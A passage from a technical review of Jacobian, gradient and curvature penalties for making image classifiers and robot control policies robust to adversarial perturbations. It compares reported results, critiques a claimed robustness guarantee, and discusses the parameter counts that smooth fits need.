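Hoffman and colleagues found that training took about 1.3 times as long as normal on MNIST and up to twice as long for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The table gives their results on clean test images, using a smaller convolutional network for CIFAR-10.

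| Regulariser | MNIST accuracy | MNIST ‖J‖ | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ‖J‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |

The penalty shrank the Jacobian about thirtyfold on both data sets and lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.4 points. Dropout gave the best CIFAR-10 accuracy and the largest Jacobian. Some of the penalty's reduction may come from smaller scores, which don't move the decision boundary.

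The penalised networks were also harder to fool, both with PGD and with an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest successful ℓ2 change. On MNIST the penalty alone beat adversarial training, but that training was weak: it used single FGSM steps of at most 0.01, while the PGD attack could change each pixel by 0.13. In a single run on ImageNet, an 18-layer network became more resistant to attacks but not to random noise. The Carlini–Wagner attack never fooled the 18-layer networks on some images, and Hoffman and colleagues say they had not tuned it carefully. A better attack might succeed with smaller changes.

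### Robots and layer-wise versions

The random-vector estimate is still in use. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) applies it to classifiers and draws the vectors in score space, because drawing them in input space would require an extra forward pass. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) compares the sum of squares with other norms of the Jacobian, including the spectral norm. In the three-class example, the spectral norm is 2.30 and the root of the sum of squares is 2.65.

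Robotics has become a common application, usually with the aim of stopping jerky movements. A robot's policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in a state s. *DAMP* (2026), on humanoid walking, penalises

‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖₂².

This penalty is another random-vector estimate. During training, such policies usually add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a mean action. The gradient is then the noise multiplied by the Jacobian of the mean action and divided by σ², so the average penalty is ‖J‖²/σ². *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) reports that earlier humanoid projects used the penalty mainly to limit oscillation.

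Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, object that each noisy action covers only one direction of the Jacobian, so the estimate needs many samples. They penalise the full Jacobian, which makes each training iteration about 1.5 times slower with an ordinary network. To avoid this, they designed a network that takes only the reference motion as input and outputs a matrix, which multiplies the robot's state to give the action. This matrix is the Jacobian, so the penalty adds almost no computation. Their objection may matter less with large batches, since a single random vector per image worked well on MNIST, though successive states of one robot are less independent than shuffled images.

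*RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added the penalty to a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. In simulated tasks with shifted, rotated, recoloured or partly covered images, the arm succeeded 82.5% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier method. The disturbances were not adversarial, and a second penalty on abrupt changes to the policy may have contributed to the gain. The paper's supporting theorem assumes a limit on the Jacobian in every state, while the penalty averages over visited states. Theorem 2.1 and Ω differ in the same way.

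Layer-wise versions avoid the backward pass through the whole network. *DREG* adds up φ′(z)²‖w‖² over the units of each layer, where w is a unit's weight vector, z its input and φ′ the slope of its activation. In 960 training runs on images, text, tables and heart signals, average accuracy was 76.70% with DREG, 76.55% with dropout and 76.27% without regularisation. The difference between DREG and dropout was not statistically significant. Half of the data sets were noisy, but the study included no adversarial attacks.

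### Four penalties on a two-class network

*On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness* derives exact formulas for two-class ReLU networks. These networks are linear around almost every input, so two numbers describe each image: the length ν of the gradient of the lead, and the probability p of the correct class.

If the correct class leads by m, then p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The first derivative of the loss with respect to m is −(1 − p), and the second is p(1 − p). Moving the image a unit distance along the gradient changes m by ν, so

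- the squared loss gradient is (1 − p)²ν²,
- the largest curvature of the loss is p(1 − p)ν²,
- the cross-Lipschitz penalty is ν²/2,
- the Jacobian penalty is ν²/2 plus half the squared length of ∇f₁ + ∇f₂.

For ν = 2 and no shared slope, the values are as follows.

| Probability of the correct class | Squared loss gradient | Curvature | Cross-Lipschitz and Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
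| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 2 |

The loss-gradient penalty is nearly zero for images the network classifies confidently, while the cross-Lipschitz penalty does not depend on confidence. The curvature penalty is in between. CURE penalises a squared change in the gradient, so at p = 0.9 its value would be closer to 0.36² = 0.13. The curvature in the table comes entirely from the cross-entropy loss. None of the formulas accounts for a bend in the network away from the image, such as the one in the earlier kinked classifier.

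Like the loss-gradient penalty, the curvature penalty eventually falls as the scores grow, but it starts falling at a lead of 2.40 rather than 1.28. The paper reports that the average lead in one set of MNIST networks was only about 0.001, so shrinking either penalty would also shrink the slope. This figure is hard to believe, because a lead of 0.001 means a probability of barely more than 50%, and networks trained with cross-entropy to 99.6% accuracy are normally far more confident.

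The researchers trained ten copies each of two small networks to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then fine-tuned them with each penalty at a range of weights λ. They attacked the fine-tuned networks with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The cross-Lipschitz and Jacobian penalties performed about equally in almost every test. The curvature penalty did best once λ was reasonably large, and at λ = 6.4 the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average change of nearly 2.0 to succeed. Three deeper networks on two-class CIFAR-10 tasks gave similar results for the cross-Lipschitz and Jacobian penalties.

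The curvature result is weaker than it appears because the experiments compare penalties at equal λ rather than at equal accuracy on clean images, and the table shows that the penalties differ greatly in strength at the same λ. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made the fairer comparison, at equal vulnerability, but did not include a curvature penalty. The paper leaves out the curvature penalty for more than two classes, where it requires approximations.

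### When the Jacobian and cross-Lipschitz penalties agree

The paper proves that the two penalties are equivalent for two classes if training adjusts only the final layer. Subtracting the average of the two final weight vectors from each removes any slope the two scores share. This lowers the Jacobian penalty without changing the decisions, the loss or ν, so the scores have no shared slope at the optimum under that penalty. Both penalties then equal ν²/2.

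The argument also holds beyond the cases in the paper. Any network with an unrestricted linear final layer allows the same subtraction, whatever the other layers do and however many classes (K) there are. The lowest achievable objective is then the same for both penalties if the cross-Lipschitz λ is K/2 times the Jacobian λ, which is a factor of 500 for ImageNet. Gradient descent may still reach different weights under the two penalties. But when Jakubovitz and Giryes found that the Jacobian penalty worked better, the reason was probably λ or the training schedule rather than what the penalties measure.

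### A formula that is not a guarantee

The same paper offers a formula for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters a correct decision:

r = (√(1 + 2pξ/(1 − p)) − 1) / (pν), with ξ = log 2 + log p.

Here ξ is the amount by which the loss must rise. The paper says the result gives "a formal guarantee" of robustness for piecewise linear networks. A linear two-class model is the simplest test, because its exact distance to the boundary is the lead, log(p/(1 − p)), divided by the slope, ν. For ν = 2, the two distances are as follows.

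| Probability of the correct class | Formula | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| 0.9 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 5.39 | 2.30 |
| 0.999 | 18.1 | 3.45 |

At p = 0.9, a change of 1.2 flips the decision, although the formula puts the limit at 1.33. The formula is therefore not a lower bound, even for a linear model. It comes from the quadratic approximation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which holds the curvature at its value at the image. But the curvature scales with p(1 − p), which rises from 0.09 to 0.25 as the lead shrinks from 2.2 to zero. The loss therefore grows faster than the approximation predicts, and the formula overestimates the limit for every correctly classified image, especially those the model classifies most confidently.

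ReLU networks add a second problem because ν can change as soon as a unit switches, as in the kinked classifier. Croce and colleagues' bound avoids this because it extends no further than the nearest possible switch. For more than two classes, the paper also sets the loss threshold at log K. With ten classes, this corresponds to a correct-class probability of 0.1, but another class can be more probable as soon as that probability drops below one half.

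### Measured slopes and accuracy

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) asked in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* whether making a network robust has to reduce its accuracy. They first measured the distance between images of different classes. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes was 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. On SVHN, after they removed three faulty examples, the smallest distance was 0.094, three times the budget.

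They then proved that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest image of that class, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score. At an image of the correct class, that class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. A change of length r moves each score by at most 1, so no other class can score lower than the correct one. The measurements cover only the images in the data sets, so they support the assumption about separation but don't prove it. The theorem also doesn't show whether training can find such a classifier.

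To see how close training comes, they used ten gradient steps to search around each test image for the largest ratio of score change to input change. The table gives the average ratio and the accuracy under ten steps of PGD. They attacked Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet classes, with a budget of 0.005.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 slope | Restricted ImageNet clean | Restricted ImageNet PGD | Restricted ImageNet slope |
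|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 | 93.5% | 7.9% | 32,229 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 29 | 88.5% | 62.1% | 887 |
| Local linearity | 91.4% | 22.1% | 95 | 93.4% | 52.6% | 4,796 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 | 90.3% | 82.3% | 288 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28 | 92.3% | 79.9% | 2,145 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 201 |

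Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training and TRADES produce much smoother networks than the two penalties. This is broadly true, but on CIFAR-10 the gradient penalty gives almost the same slope as adversarial training and half the accuracy under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 gives a steeper slope than the gradient penalty but is 18 points more accurate under attack. The measure also does not account for the margin and includes slopes that all the scores share, and a ten-step search can miss the steepest point.

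The penalties can probably do better than they did in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, who say they did not aim for the best performance from any method. Qin and colleagues' local linearity network had 52.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a stronger test, and one of Finlay and Oberman's penalised networks had about 41% under attacks of almost the same size.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of its training images correctly under PGD, but only 43.5% of the test images. With the gradient penalty, the figures were 25% and 21%. Adversarial training made the network robust on the training images but generalised badly, while the gradient penalty gave little robustness even on the training images. Adding dropout to TRADES with β = 6 raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and lowered the slope from 13 to 8, but dropout did not help adversarial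 training on CIFAR-10.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

The classifier in that existence proof has to store every training image. A theorem in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) suggests that a model of about this size may be necessary. Fitting n numbers generally takes about n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting them smoothly takes about nd parameters when the data are noisy and each example has d input values.

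Suppose a function with M parameters has an average squared error at least τ below the noise level σ². Then, with high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least

(τ/σ) √(nd/M).

For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the square root is 28 with M = 60,000 parameters and 1 with M = 47 million. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the bound.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

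- Small changes to the parameters change the function only slightly, and no parameter is larger than some polynomial in n and d.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely strays far from its average: the probability of a deviation of t or more is at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere qualify.
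- The labels contain noise that the inputs cannot predict, and the function fits some of that noise.

The formula comes from bounding the chance that a network fits random labels of 1 and −1. By isoperimetry, the values of a single function fixed in advance cannot often be near both 1 and −1, so the function is near one of the two with a probability of only about exp(−d/L²). Its chance of matching n labels is then about exp(−nd/L²). The chance that any function in a family of N matches them is at most N times larger, and a network with M bounded parameters behaves like a family with log N of about M. A good fit is therefore unlikely unless M is at least about nd/L².

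The result is close to the best possible. A sum of n small bumps, one centred on each training point, fits the data with a moderate slope and uses n(d + 1) parameters.

The theorem bounds the steepest slope, while gradient penalties reduce the average slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. A network with far too few parameters to be smooth could therefore have a tiny gradient penalty.

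The original theorem's limit on parameter size is necessary for three-layer networks, but *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that it is unnecessary for two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise linear activations. With m hidden units, the bound is about √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. The proof uses the fact that bends in different places cannot cancel, so a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot contain a bend sharper than 2L. The isoperimetry assumption matters more, since *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for general data, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. The original theorem concerns squared error, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a version for classifiers that also accounts for their confidence.

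Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. To get this figure, they replaced the number of pixels with a much smaller guess at the data's effective dimension, and they call this discussion highly speculative. The largest LipNeXt has two billion parameters, so nobody has yet tested the estimate with a network of 10 billion or more.

### The methods side by side

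The compute figures and results below come from different networks, budgets and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the penalties. Compute figures are relative to ordinary training unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Method | Quantity controlled | Where training evaluates it | Cost | Best evidence | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | Gradient differences between all pairs of scores | Training images | 10 times with exact gradients | Attack distances two to three times those with weight decay or dropout on CIFAR-10, under one weak attack | Only with a separate bound on nearby slopes |
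| Jacobian penalty | Gradients of all scores | Training images | 1.3 to 2 times | Larger attack distances on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Only with a separate bound on nearby slopes |
| Loss-gradient penalty | Gradient of the loss | Training images | 2.5 times | 51.58% under AutoAttack on ImageNet at 4/255 | No |
| CURE | Change in the loss gradient | Each image and one point nearby | One extra gradient and double backpropagation | 38.50% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | No |
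| Local linearity regularisation | Error of a straight-line prediction of the loss | Worst point that a short search finds | A fifth of 30-step adversarial training | 52.84% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Only with the exact worst error |
| GradAlign | Direction of the loss gradient | Each image and one random point | 3 times one-step adversarial training | 44.54% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | No |
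| ELLE | Departure of the loss from a straight line | Three points on a random line | Less than half of GradAlign | 42.78% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | No |
| TRADES | Change in the class probabilities | Worst point that a ten-step search finds | Ten attack steps per batch | 53.08% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 | No |
| Adversarial training | Loss on attacked images | Worst point that a search finds | 3.9 times with three steps | 56.12% under AutoAttack on ImageNet at 4/255 | No |
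| LipNeXt | Lipschitz constant of every layer | All possible inputs | An orthogonal weight update at every step | 81.7% certified on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 | Yes |
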